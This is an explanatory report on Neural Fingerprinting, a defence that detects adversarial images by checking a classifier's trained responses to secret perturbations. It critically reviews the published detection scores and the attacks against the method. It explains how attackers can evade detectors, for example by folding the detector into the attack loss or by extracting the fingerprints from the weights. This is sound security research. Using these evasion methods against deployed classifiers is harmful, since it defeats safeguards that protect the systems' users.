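# Neural Fingerprinting (NeuralFP): detecting adversarial examples with secret perturbation responses

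## Adversarial examples, detectors and what an attacker knows

Neural Fingerprinting (NeuralFP) is a method for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs (in practice, images) that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The defender trains an image classifier so that its output changes in a prescribed way when certain small, secret perturbations are added to a real image, then rejects any input for which the output doesn't change that way. Four researchers at Caltech proposed the method in March 2018 and reported detection scores of 98 to 100%, where guessing would score 50%. In 2019 they published an attack that lowered the score to about 50%. The attack requires knowing the secret perturbations, and they still report high detection rates against attackers who don't know them.

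The paper exists in two forms. Sumanth Dathathri, Stephan Zheng, Richard Murray and Yisong Yue wrote the earlier one, *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting*, whose second version is dated 29 March 2018. The later one, *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, adds a fifth author, Tianwei Yin of the University of Texas at Austin. It dates from 2019 (its reference list includes a paper from February of that year). A fingerprint is a secret perturbation paired with the output change it should produce. In 2018 the authors reported that the method could hold even against an attacker who knew the fingerprints, but they left open whether a stronger attack might fool it. In the 2019 abstract they present the method as a defense against attackers who do not know the fingerprints, and mention a new attack that works for those who do.

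"Fingerprinting" also refers to an unrelated technique that owners use to prove ownership of a model by testing whether a suspect model is a copy, as in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019). *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024), like NeuralFP, is about detecting adversarial examples, but its detector is built from random selections of the network's internal activations.

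### How a small change produces a wrong answer

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to a natural image x (one not made with malicious intent) but that the classifier puts in a different class. If the attacker chose that class beforehand, the example is "targeted". Three common measures of closeness are the number of pixels that differ (L0), the straight-line distance between the two images treated as lists of numbers (L2), and the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). When any of these is small, the two images will probably look alike to a person.

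Finding such an image is easier than it sounds, because the attacker can borrow the machinery of training. To train a network, one computes how its error, the loss L, changes with each weight, and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels so that it rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, does this in a single step:

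x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Every pixel goes up or down by the same small amount ε, and only the direction depends on the gradient.

A toy classifier takes an image with three pixels, a, b and c, and computes the score 2a − 3b + c. It labels the image "bird" if the score is positive and "bus" if it is negative. An image of a bird with pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) scores 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the classifier labels it correctly. The loss for this image rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers a and c and raises b, each by ε = 0.05. The image becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.25) and its score becomes 0.9 − 1.35 + 0.25 = −0.2, so the classifier now labels it "bus".

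Real images have many more pixels, which helps the attacker. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set, has 784. If every pixel had a weight of size 1, the same step of 0.05 would move the score by about 39. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving it by only about 1.4. This is why a classifier can handle random noise well and still fail on a change no larger than the noise. Deep networks are not linear like the toy example, but over a short step the gradient is usually accurate enough to show how to change the pixels.

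These are the attacks that appear in the NeuralFP experiments:

- FGSM takes the single step above. Some papers write FGM.
- BIM-a, a variant of the basic iterative method, repeats small FGSM steps and stops as soon as the classifier errs.
- BIM-b takes a fixed number of those steps, 50 in these experiments, and so tends to carry the image well past the point of error.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes the two most effective pixels at a time until the label changes.
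- Carlini-Wagner L2 (CW-L2) searches for the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that produces a wrong label.
- SPSA, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, does without gradients and estimates a useful direction from the classifier's outputs on randomly shifted copies of the image.

CW-L2 deserves a closer look, since most attacks on detectors build on it. It minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

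The first part keeps the change small. The second, ℓ, uses the logits, the per-class scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities. It measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin the attacker chose. The constant c sets the balance between the two parts. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the image changes too much, so the attack finds c by binary search.

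All the gradient attacks need the network's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute network and attack that, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Carlini and Wagner tried this on MNIST with two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data. Examples made on one fooled the other 98% of the time. This required larger changes, with a mean distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack on a network whose weights they had.

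### Flagging instead of resisting

A robust classifier labels an image correctly even after an attacker has altered it. The usual way to build one is to attack the network during training and train it to label the altered images correctly. Dathathri and colleagues write in the 2019 revision that robust training needs more data, may reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and gives protection that does not carry over well to other kinds of attack. A network trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel can still fail when the attacker makes large changes to a few.

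A detector only decides whether an input looks tampered with, and the system abstains if it does. Abstaining helps only where something else can take over, and a detector that rejects too many clean images is itself a nuisance. NeuralFP is a detection method, although the same network classifies the image and supplies the responses that the detector checks.

Most detectors give each image a suspicion score and reject those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more real images. Nearly all NeuralFP results are AUC-ROC values, which summarize performance over every possible threshold. The AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose three real images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three adversarial ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial image has the higher score in eight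 of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC-ROC is 8/9, or 89%. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%. Values below 50% do occur, and mean that the detector usually scores real images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. Because the AUC-ROC isn't tied to a particular threshold, even a high value doesn't show how many real images a working system would reject.

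By early 2018, detectors had a poor record. Carlini and Wagner say researchers turned to detection because no defense had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly. Researchers hoped that adversarial images differed from natural ones in some intrinsic way that a test could pick up. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than believed even when the attacker ignored the detector. Against attacks tailored to them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

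Carlini and Wagner included the detector in the attacker's loss. One of the ten was a second network trained to separate natural from adversarial digits, and it caught 98% of CW-L2 attacks that were not designed to evade it. They merged the classifier and this detector into a single function with an extra class meaning "adversarial", then ran their usual attack on the merged function with an ordinary class as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the mean distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another detector used a real statistical difference, but it was specific to MNIST, whose digits have blank margins that typical attacks fill with faint grey. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

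Some of their results show that testing against weak attacks can make a detector look better than it is. One design caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples on CIFAR-10, but against CW-L2 the best version they could train caught 81% while rejecting 28% of real images. A strong attack can also give misleading results if its loss is badly designed. When they first tailored an attack to a detector that relied on randomness, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, because the loss was scaled in a way that left no constant c that worked well. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is sound. NeuralFP similarly survived several tailored attacks before its developers found one that optimized properly.

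The leading new detector at the time rested on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how fast the number of neighbors grows with distance from a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbors, and in a solid block eight times, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argue that real images lie on surfaces of fairly low dimension and that an attack, free to alter every pixel, pushes an image off them into a region of higher dimension. They estimate LID from an image's nearest neighbors at each layer of the network:

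LID(x) = −[(1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th of k neighbors. A simple classifier then learns to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones by these estimates. Against an optimization attack of the Carlini-Wagner kind it reached an AUC-ROC of 99.24% on MNIST and 98.94% on CIFAR-10, where the best combination of older measures reached 95.35% and 93.77%.

Ma and colleagues also tried a tailored attack, which failed on at least 95.7% of images, but they called their work a proof of concept and had not tuned their attacks for strength. In March, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID was ineffective on adversarial examples made on a different network. That month, Dathathri and colleagues still called LID the strongest known detector and used it as their baseline.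 By December, Zheng (2018) had counted it among the detectors that attackers with full knowledge had effectively broken, in a talk in Bengaluru titled *Towards Robust Deep Learning*.

### Three levels of knowledge, under changing names

A detection score means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. For NeuralFP, it matters whether the attacker knew the network's weights, and whether the attacker knew the fingerprints and threshold. From here on, this report uses the terms of the 2019 revision, which differ from those of 2018.

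| The attacker knows | March 2018 paper | 2019 revision |
|---|---|---|
| neither weights nor fingerprints | not considered | black-box |
| the weights but not the fingerprints | "blackbox" | grey-box |
| both | "whitebox" | white-box |

The terms in the middle row are easy to misread. Every attacker in the March 2018 paper has the weights, so a "blackbox" result there would now be called grey-box, and it comes from a more demanding test than the word suggests. Zheng's talk uses "greybox / partial-whitebox" for the same attacker. Even the 2019 revision is inconsistent, because the captions of two results tables keep "partial-white-box" and "whitebox" for attackers who lack the fingerprints.

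Both versions also use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe *defenses*, where the terms refer to the defender's knowledge of the attack. NeuralFP is a black-box defense in this sense because it trains on no attacks. LID needs sample attacks for training, and on CIFAR-10 its score against the optimization attack falls from 98.94% to 93.32% when those samples come only from FGSM.

In practice, a grey-box attacker has a copy of the classifier, but the fingerprint check runs on a server the attacker cannot reach. A white-box attacker might hold the device that runs both the classifier and the check, and read the fingerprints from its memory. Dathathri and colleagues compare the fingerprints to a cryptographic key and invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

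Carlini and Wagner classify attackers differently. Their weakest attacker has the classifier's weights but does not know that a detector exists. The table does not show that most of NeuralFP's grey-box scores come from roughly this kind of attack. These attacks are the standard forms of FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW-L2, none of which targets the fingerprint check. Carlini and Wagner hold that any defense should pass such a test trivially. Only the 2019 revision includes a grey-box attacker who knows about the check and draws random fingerprints in the hope of satisfying the secret ones.

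## How the fingerprints are trained into a network and checked

To set up NeuralFP, the defender picks N small perturbations, each an image-sized grid of numbers to add to an input. Dathathri and colleagues draw every number at random, uniformly between −ε and ε. All K classes share the same N perturbations, but each class has its own targets. A target is the change in output that the network should show when the defender adds a given perturbation to a real image of that class. In symbols, each fingerprint is

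χ^(i,j) = (Δxⁱ, Δy^(i,j)), for i = 1, …, N and j = 1, …, K

Here Δxⁱ is the i-th perturbation and Δy^(i,j) is its target for class j, a list of K numbers. Several of the CIFAR-10 tests use N = 30 perturbations and ε = 0.003, which gives 300 targets across the ten classes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.003 is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file (1/255, or about 0.004), so a person couldn't see it.

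In most experiments, the targets follow a simple pattern. In the March 2018 version, the true class's score should rise by 0.7 and every other score should fall by 0.235. In the 2019 revision, the true class's score should fall by 0.75 and the others should rise by 0.25. For tests against a grey-box attacker who knows about the check, the authors draw every target entry at random between −0.5 and 0.5 so that the attacker can't assume a pattern. They report that the method isn't sensitive to these choices.

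### The training loss

The "scores" in these targets are normalized logits. If h(x) is the list of logits for an image x, the network's response to a perturbation is

F(x, Δxⁱ) = φ(x + Δxⁱ) − φ(x), where φ(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

Dividing by the length ‖h(x)‖ prevents the network from matching the target responses just by scaling up its logits. Suppose a perturbation lowers the true class's raw logit by 0.075 and the target is −0.75. Without normalization, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten would hit the target without changing the label or the logits' relative sizes. Ordinary training already favors larger logits because, as *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) explains, once the network classifies a training image correctly, a longer logit vector lowers the usual cross-entropy loss further. After normalization, only the vector's direction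 matters, so the network has to learn a different response to the perturbation.

The fingerprint loss for an image whose true class is k is

L_fp = Σᵢ ‖F(x, Δxⁱ) − Δy^(i,k)‖²

and training minimizes L₀ + α · L_fp over all training images. L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, and α balances the two. (The 2018 version divides L_fp by N, which only changes what a given α means.) An image of a bird trains only the bird responses.

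This is hard to train because, with ten classes, a perturbation too faint to see usually has to turn the network's output by about 60 degrees. The usual targets have a length of about 1, which is the distance between two vectors of length 1 at that angle. Under the 2019 targets, the true class loses 1.0 relative to every other class. In a ten-entry vector of length 1, no entry can lead all the others by more than about 1.05, so a network that met these targets exactly would almost always change its label. The 2018 targets instead require the true class to gain 0.935 on the others, so it can lead them by at most 0.12 before the perturbation. Dathathri and colleagues don't explain why they reversed the signs, but this may be part of the reason.

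The defender is therefore deliberately making the network oversensitive to N particular patterns. This need not harm classification, because the label comes from the unperturbed image. In the talk where he presented NeuralFP, Zheng also described stability training, an earlier method that instead trains a network to give nearly the same output when an image is slightly perturbed.

### Checking an input

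At test time the detector runs the network on the input and on the N perturbed copies. It then computes the average gap between the responses and each class's targets:

D(x, j) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖F(x, Δxⁱ) − Δy^(i,j)‖

NeuralFP accepts an input x if D(x, j) is at most the threshold τ for at least one class j, and rejects it otherwise. Zheng calls this a "local consistency check".

In an invented example, a network has three classes, two perturbations and a threshold of 0.3. For both perturbations, the class-1 target is (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25), and the targets for classes 2 and 3 have −0.75 in second and third place, respectively. The responses to a real image of class 1 are (−0.70, 0.22, 0.27) and (−0.80, 0.30, 0.24). Their gaps to the class-1 targets are 0.06 and 0.07, an average of about 0.07, so the detector accepts the image. The response to an altered image is close to zero, at (−0.05, 0.10,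 −0.02) for both perturbations. Its average gap is therefore above the threshold for every class, at 0.77 for class 1, 0.94 for class 2 and 0.80 for class 3, and the detector rejects the image.

The rule has a loophole, because a match with *any* class is enough. If an attacker makes the network label a bird "bus" but the network's output still changes under the perturbations as it should for a bird, the image passes. Comparing the changes only with the predicted class's targets would be stricter.

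### What holds for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, a much simpler case, Dathathri and colleagues can explain exactly why an altered image should respond differently from a real one. The classifier computes ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the sign of the result is the label. The boundary between the labels is flat, and w is perpendicular to it. They assume that this boundary separates the real examples perfectly. They also measure the response as a change of label and require an exact match.

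Their theorem uses four fingerprints, all of which shift the input straight toward the boundary. The sizes of the shifts are the smallest and largest distances at which real examples of each class occur. Suppose that real negatives lie between 1 and 3 units from the boundary, and real positives between 2 and 5:

| Class | Shift toward the boundary | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| negative | 1 | label stays |
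| negative | 3 | label changes |
| positive | 2 | label stays |
| positive | 5 | label changes |

An input 0.4 units away on the negative side crosses the boundary after a shift of 1, which no real negative does. An input 4 units away on the same side does not cross after a shift of 3. The detector rejects both, and accepts only inputs between 1 and 3 units away on the negative side or between 2 and 5 on the positive side. Examples exactly at these limits need a convention. These shifts are the best ones because a smaller "label stays" shift would let in inputs nearer to the boundary than any real example, and a larger one would reject real examples.

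The check forces an attacker to make a larger change. Without it, a negative example 1 unit from the boundary needs to move only slightly more than 1 unit to get the wrong label. With it, the attacker has to move the example 3 units, to where the real positives begin. The check doesn't stop an attacker who can make a change that large.

The check also misses movement parallel to the boundary, because all four shifts run straight across it and such movement doesn't change any response. For a digit of 784 pixels, that leaves 783 directions unchecked. An attacker can move a negative across the boundary and then any distance parallel to it, into a region with no real images, and it will pass as long as it ends up 2 to 5 units from the boundary. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this in both versions. They suggest also measuring the distance to the nearest example in the dataset, which they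 noted in 2018 could take a lot of computation.

### Why the theorem guarantees nothing for deep networks

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so the direction perpendicular to it varies from image to image, and no single perturbation has a known effect on all of them. The 2018 NeuralFP paper notes that the argument for linear classifiers still applies if the network's internal features make the classes linearly separable, perhaps only locally. But the defender perturbs pixels, and would need pixel changes that move those features by the right amount for every image.

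The theorem also uses perturbations that point along w, whereas for deep networks the best direction isn't clear, according to the paper, and NeuralFP draws perturbations at random. A random direction in 784 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given w (the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.04), so a linear classifier would barely respond to one. A deep network responds because the defender has trained it to, but the theorem doesn't cover how that trained response behaves away from the training images.

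For detection to work, the fingerprint response has to carry over to real images that the network hasn't seen and break down on altered images. The network's outputs vary continuously, so it also responds correctly to inputs very close to a real image it has fitted well. The response therefore has to break down within the short distance that the attacker moves the image. The fingerprint loss doesn't enforce this because it includes no altered images, so whether it happens has to be tested by experiment.

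One experiment in the paper shows the intended effect. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units each was trained to separate two round clouds of points in a plane. After ordinary training, the boundary was almost straight. After training with fingerprints, it bent, and the fingerprint loss was low only in regions around the two clouds. A detector with a suitable threshold would accept those regions and reject the rest of the plane, including points far along the boundary, which the linear fingerprints miss. This is encouraging, but a plane is easy to fill with training points and inspect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and nobody can map the loss in that many dimensions. An attacker needs to find only one point near the original image where the loss is low.

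### Computing cost

The check needs only N + 1 forward passes (runs of the network), one on the input and one on each of its N perturbed copies. All classes share the same perturbations, so the response F(x, Δxⁱ) doesn't depend on the class, and the rest of the check only compares short lists of numbers. Dathathri and colleagues put the extra computation at O(NK) passes and suggest going through the classes one by one until one matches, but under their own definitions the passes don't have to be repeated for each class. For CIFAR-10 with 30 perturbations, this means 31 passes instead of about 300. The reduction grows with the number of classes, and the passes can run in parallel.

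By the same count, training takes N + 1 passes per image if every step uses the full fingerprint loss. The method is simple to implement, as its developers say, but with 30 perturbations training could take many times as much computation as usual.

### Can an attacker guess the fingerprints?

The main argument for the method's security is that the fingerprints are secret. Dathathri and colleagues consider an attacker who lacks only the targets and knows that every entry is +1 or −1. With N perturbations and K classes, a brute-force search would cover on the order of 2^(NK) combinations. For 30 perturbations and ten classes, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2018 they conjectured that reverse-engineering fingerprints is exponentially hard for models in general, and left a proof to future research. In the revision, they say only that brute-force search "can be combinatorially hard".

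In this example, however, an attacker who has the weights and knows the perturbations doesn't need to search for the targets, because the defender has trained the network to produce them. The attacker can add each perturbation to a real bird image and measure how the output changes, which gives the bird targets apart from some training error. This takes N + 1 forward passes per class.

Finding the perturbations is harder, since each consists of thousands of random numbers. But the weights contain information about them, because each one changes the output by a large amount in the same direction on real images of one class. An attacker could use gradients to search for small perturbations that have this effect. Neither version of the paper reports trying this.

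*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, provided that the secret is easy to replace if it leaks and that nobody can extract any information about it by querying the system. The paper's example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a network's output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output. Fingerprints do poorly on the first condition because the defender has to retrain the network to change them. Whether they meet the second condition is unproven, and a grey-box attacker has the network's weights as well as query access.

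Extraction may not even be necessary. The attacker needs an image that has the wrong label and an average gap below the threshold, and in 2018 the authors wrote this down as an optimization problem:

maximize L(x′, y) subject to D(x′, j) < τ for some class j

They argued that finding an image that passes is difficult because the set of acceptable images isn't convex, so a search can get stuck, and because a low threshold makes the set small. A random attacker would probably fail for these reasons, but attackers follow gradients, and ordinary attacks on deep networks routinely succeed on nonconvex problems. The figure 2^(NK) is the number of possible lists of targets, and it does not limit how quickly an optimizer can find an image that passes. In 2019 the authors found such an image when the fingerprints were known.

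An attacker who doesn't know the fingerprints can still try expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used against defenses with random parts. The attacker draws fresh fingerprints from the known distribution at every step and lowers the average loss over them. NeuralFP withstood this attack in its own paper's test, possibly because the network was trained on a single fixed set of fingerprints. Freshly drawn perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the secret ones, so the attacker may learn little from the network's response to them. If so, the test is little evidence of how NeuralFP would fare against an attacker who first extracts the real perturbations from the weights.

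Other defenses with secret keys have been vulnerable even while the key stayed secret. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) examined one that shuffles the pixels within blocks of an image according to a key, and concluded that cryptographic principles alone do not prevent efficient attacks. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) attribute the success of adaptive attacks to the attacker being able to approximate the defended model's outputs, which doesn't require finding the key.

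## The detection rates the authors reported

Dathathri and colleagues tested NeuralFP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MiniImagenet-20, a set of larger photographs in 20 classes from ImageNet. For each dataset, they trained a network with fingerprints and drew 1,328 test images at random. They discarded the images the network misclassified, used each attack to make an altered copy of each remaining image, and computed the AUC-ROC on equal numbers of real and altered images. They ran a grid search over the number (N) and size (ε) of the perturbations and reported the best scores.

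### Standard attacks

The main tests use grey-box attacks that ignore the fingerprint check. On CIFAR-10, NeuralFP compares with LID as follows (AUC-ROC, %):

| Attack | NeuralFP | LID, trained on FGSM only | LID, trained on the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.96 | 82.38 | 82.38 |
| BIM-a | 99.91 | 82.51 | 82.30 |
| BIM-b | 99.95 | 91.61 | 99.78 |
| JSMA | 99.91 | 89.93 | 95.87 |
| CW-L2 | 98.87 | 93.32 | 98.94 |

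On average, NeuralFP scores 11.8 points higher than LID trained only on FGSM, and about 8 points higher than LID trained on the attack being tested. Most of the 8-point lead comes from FGSM and BIM-a. Against CW-L2, the strongest of the five attacks, the two methods score the same when LID is trained on it.

NeuralFP and LID were probably not tested on the same altered images. In 2018 the authors thanked Xingjun Ma, LID's lead developer, for the baseline numbers, and the 98.94% for CW-L2 is the figure that Ma and colleagues had published. LID was therefore probably tested on attacks against an ordinary network, while NeuralFP was tested on attacks against a network trained with fingerprints. The grid search may also favor NeuralFP. NeuralFP trains on no attacks, but the authors chose N and ε by their scores against the attacks, which brings in some knowledge of them, and they don't mention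 using separate images for that choice.

The 2019 revision adds two older detectors as baselines. Kernel density (KD) measures how close an image's last hidden layer is to those of training images in the same class. Bayesian uncertainty (BU) switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary. On CIFAR-10, KD scores between 62.76% and 90.77%, and BU between 3.26% and 89.89%. On MNIST, BU scores below 28% against every attack, so reversing its verdicts would have improved its score. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Carlini and Wagner, who found that BU caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST while wrongly rejecting fewer than 1% of real images. They also found KD useless against CW-L2 on CIFAR-10, where the revision reports 90.77%. The baselines' scores evidently depend a lot on how the detectors are set up. Carlini and Wagner had already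 broken both detectors with tailored attacks, so beating them is weak evidence of security.

On MNIST, where LID was already strong, NeuralFP scores between 99.74% and 100%, while LID trained on FGSM scores between 96.36% and 99.72%. On MiniImagenet-20, NeuralFP scores 99.96% against FGSM and 99.68% against BIM-b. The authors did not run JSMA or CW-L2 there because these attacks took too much computation, so they did not test the strongest attack on the largest images. They also had no LID scores to compare with on this dataset. The revision adds an attack that shifts brightness between neighboring pixels, which can mimic small rotations and translations. NeuralFP scores 98.14% against it on CIFAR-10.

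Some of the attack settings make detection easier. On MNIST, FGSM and BIM could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person would easily notice. The authors ran CW-L2 with a margin of zero, which lets it stop as soon as the target class has the highest score. The resulting images barely cross the decision boundary, so small changes can undo them. When Carlini and Wagner tested a defense that blurs each image, it undid 80% of such low-margin examples, and the attacker had to triple the distortion for them to still work after blurring.

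The revision is also inconsistent about how often the attacks worked. Its main text gives a success rate of 99 to 100% for every attack on CIFAR-10, but an appendix lists the network's accuracy as 11.39% under FGSM and 13.33% under JSMA, which implies success rates of 87 to 89%. If the test included altered images that the network still classified correctly, NeuralFP got credit for detecting attacks that had failed.

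### Accuracy and sensitivity to settings

Training with fingerprints did not noticeably reduce classification accuracy. The networks correctly labeled about 99.3% of MNIST images and 85% of CIFAR-10 images, which the authors describe as similar to the same networks without fingerprints. These figures count every image, including real ones that the detector would reject. The CIFAR-10 network was small. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which introduces a different detector, reports 92.49% accuracy for an undefended ResNet-110, a much deeper network. It is unknown whether fingerprints would reduce the accuracy of a network that good.

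The scores varied little with the choice of fingerprints. The authors trained CIFAR-10 networks with 32 random sets of fingerprints and different values of N. For each attack, the mean score was between 98% and 100%, with a standard deviation below 1%. More perturbations generally improved detection, and the authors conjecture that this is because a larger set responds to changes in more directions.

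Larger fingerprint perturbations lowered the score only against CW-L2, by roughly 4 to 8 points as ε grew about tenfold. The authors suggest that CW-L2 alters images less than the other attacks, and that large fingerprint perturbations are less sensitive to such small alterations. If so, an attacker who changes the image very little has an advantage, and the defender needs to keep ε small.

Targets that are harder to guess may make detection less accurate. In 2018 the authors tried randomly flipping the signs of the usual targets for each perturbation. The CIFAR-10 scores were above 95%, compared with 98.87% or more for the usual targets, although the authors had not tuned this version much.

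### Attackers who target the check without knowing the fingerprints

The 2019 revision adds a grey-box attacker who knows how the defender draws fingerprints but not which ones the defender drew. This attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT) and minimizes

L_adv(x′) + γ · E[L_fp(x′)]

L_adv is low when the network misclassifies the image, E[L_fp] is the average fingerprint loss over freshly drawn fingerprints, and the constant γ sets the balance between them. Each attack ran for 50,000 steps, using the optimizer that succeeds when the attacker knows the fingerprints. NeuralFP scored 100% when the attacker knew neither the perturbations nor the targets, and 99.85% when the attacker knew the targets.

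This test is more serious than the standard attacks, but it is small. It started with 100 CIFAR-10 images, and about 85 would remain after the authors discarded the misclassified ones. Even if none of 85 altered images evades detection, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%.

The revision also covers black-box attackers, who lack the weights as well. Attacks made on substitute networks, whether ordinary, adversarially trained or fingerprinted, transferred poorly, and NeuralFP detected them almost perfectly. In a harder version, the attacker knows the distribution of the fingerprints, draws new ones, and trains three substitute networks with them. The successful white-box attack works on these substitutes because the attacker knows their fingerprints, and the attacker then tries the resulting images on the real network. The real network still classified 45.1% of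 the images correctly, and NeuralFP scored 94.72% on the rest.

The 94.72% is the lowest score in any test where the attacker lacked the secret fingerprints, even though this attacker knew less than the EOT attacker. A grey-box attacker could train the same three substitutes, then use the real weights to discard the 45.1% of adversarial examples that don't transfer before sending any. The 94.72% is therefore a better guide than the near-perfect EOT scores to how well NeuralFP detects attacks from a capable grey-box attacker. It may still be too high, because the authors used only three substitutes and did not combine them with gradients from the real network.

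In the remaining black-box test, the authors sampled random points around real images. They drew a million points around each of 100 MNIST images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and half a million around each of 50 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by up to 0.25. The total is 1.25 × 10⁸ points, although the main text gives it as more than 10⁹. The authors found misclassified points around 52 of the MNIST images and 47 of the CIFAR-10 images. For each of these images, they compared the image's fingerprint loss with the lowest loss among its misclassified points. On MNIST, the real images' losses were about 3 to 30 times smaller, except for one image with a high loss. On CIFAR-10, most were about 10 times smaller.

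The random search can't support the authors' conclusions that attacks using only queries to the system would be extremely difficult and that NeuralFP removes most adversarial examples rather than just hiding them from gradient methods. Query attacks use the system's answers to choose the next input, which is far more efficient than sampling blindly in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The authors' own white-box attack later found CIFAR-10 images that pass the check with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel, about an eighth of what the random search allowed.

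### Attackers who know the fingerprints

The March 2018 paper includes one white-box test, in which the authors added the fingerprint loss to the CW-L2 objective. In the more general form that the revision uses, the attacker minimizes

‖x′ − x‖ + γ₁ · (L_CW(x′) + γ₂ · L_fp(x′))

The L_CW term produces a wrong label. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ stay constant during each optimizer run, and a binary search tries different values between runs, although in 2018 γ₂ was always 1. NeuralFP scored 98.79% on CIFAR-10 in a test that started from 1,024 images.

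The authors presented this as evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the attack was poor. CW-L2 had already lowered the score to 98.87% without knowledge of the fingerprints, so knowing them barely helped the attacker.

The revision extends the test to other attacks. For FGSM and BIM-b, the attacker subtracts γ · L_fp from the classification loss and moves the pixels so that the result rises. For each image, a search finds the largest γ that still gives a wrong label, because a larger γ puts more weight on passing the check. NeuralFP's AUC-ROC scores (%) were:

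| Attack with the fingerprint loss added | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.91 | 99.99 |
| BIM-b | 99.37 | 99.92 |
| SPSA | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| CW-L2, γ₂ = 1 | 99.17 | 97.56 |
| CW-L2, search over γ₂ | 95.04 | 97.19 |

On MNIST, searching for a better γ₂ lowered NeuralFP's score by about four points, an early sign that the balance between the two losses mattered. On CIFAR-10, FGSM did slightly worse with the fingerprints than without them, with NeuralFP scoring 99.99% instead of 99.96%. Extra information should not weaken an attack, so FGSM was using the fingerprints poorly.

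In his December 2018 talk, Zheng presented attacks with much larger budgets and claimed that they still could not fool NeuralFP. CW-L2 with the fingerprint loss ran for 20,000 steps with no limit on the size of the change. NeuralFP's scores against it ranged from 94.12% with N = 30 to 95.56% with N = 50 under the same search settings. Zheng also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back if it exceeds the allowed distance. NeuralFP scored between 99.37% and 99.74% against PGD and 99.84% against SPSA.

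One of the PGD attacks could change every pixel by up to 1.0, the full range from black to white. It could therefore turn a picture of a bird into any image, including a real photograph of a bus, which the detector would normally accept. NeuralFP still scored 99.74%, so the optimizer failed to find solutions that certainly existed. The same applies to the CW-L2 attack, which had no size limit. Zheng's list of checks for a detector included that a good attack with no size limit should succeed every time, and he mentioned unpublished attacks that were starting to work. The 2019 revision attributes the failures to conflict between the two losses, and replaces the constant weights with ones that change during the attack.

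### What the scores leave out

An AUC-ROC doesn't show false alarms, which matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly rejects 1% of real images, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 real images, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are genuine. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that watch computer networks for intruders, and concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor in their performance.

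In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be genuine. The NeuralFP tests are too small to measure a rate that low, because about 1,130 real CIFAR-10 images remain after the discards, and 0.1% of those is about one image.

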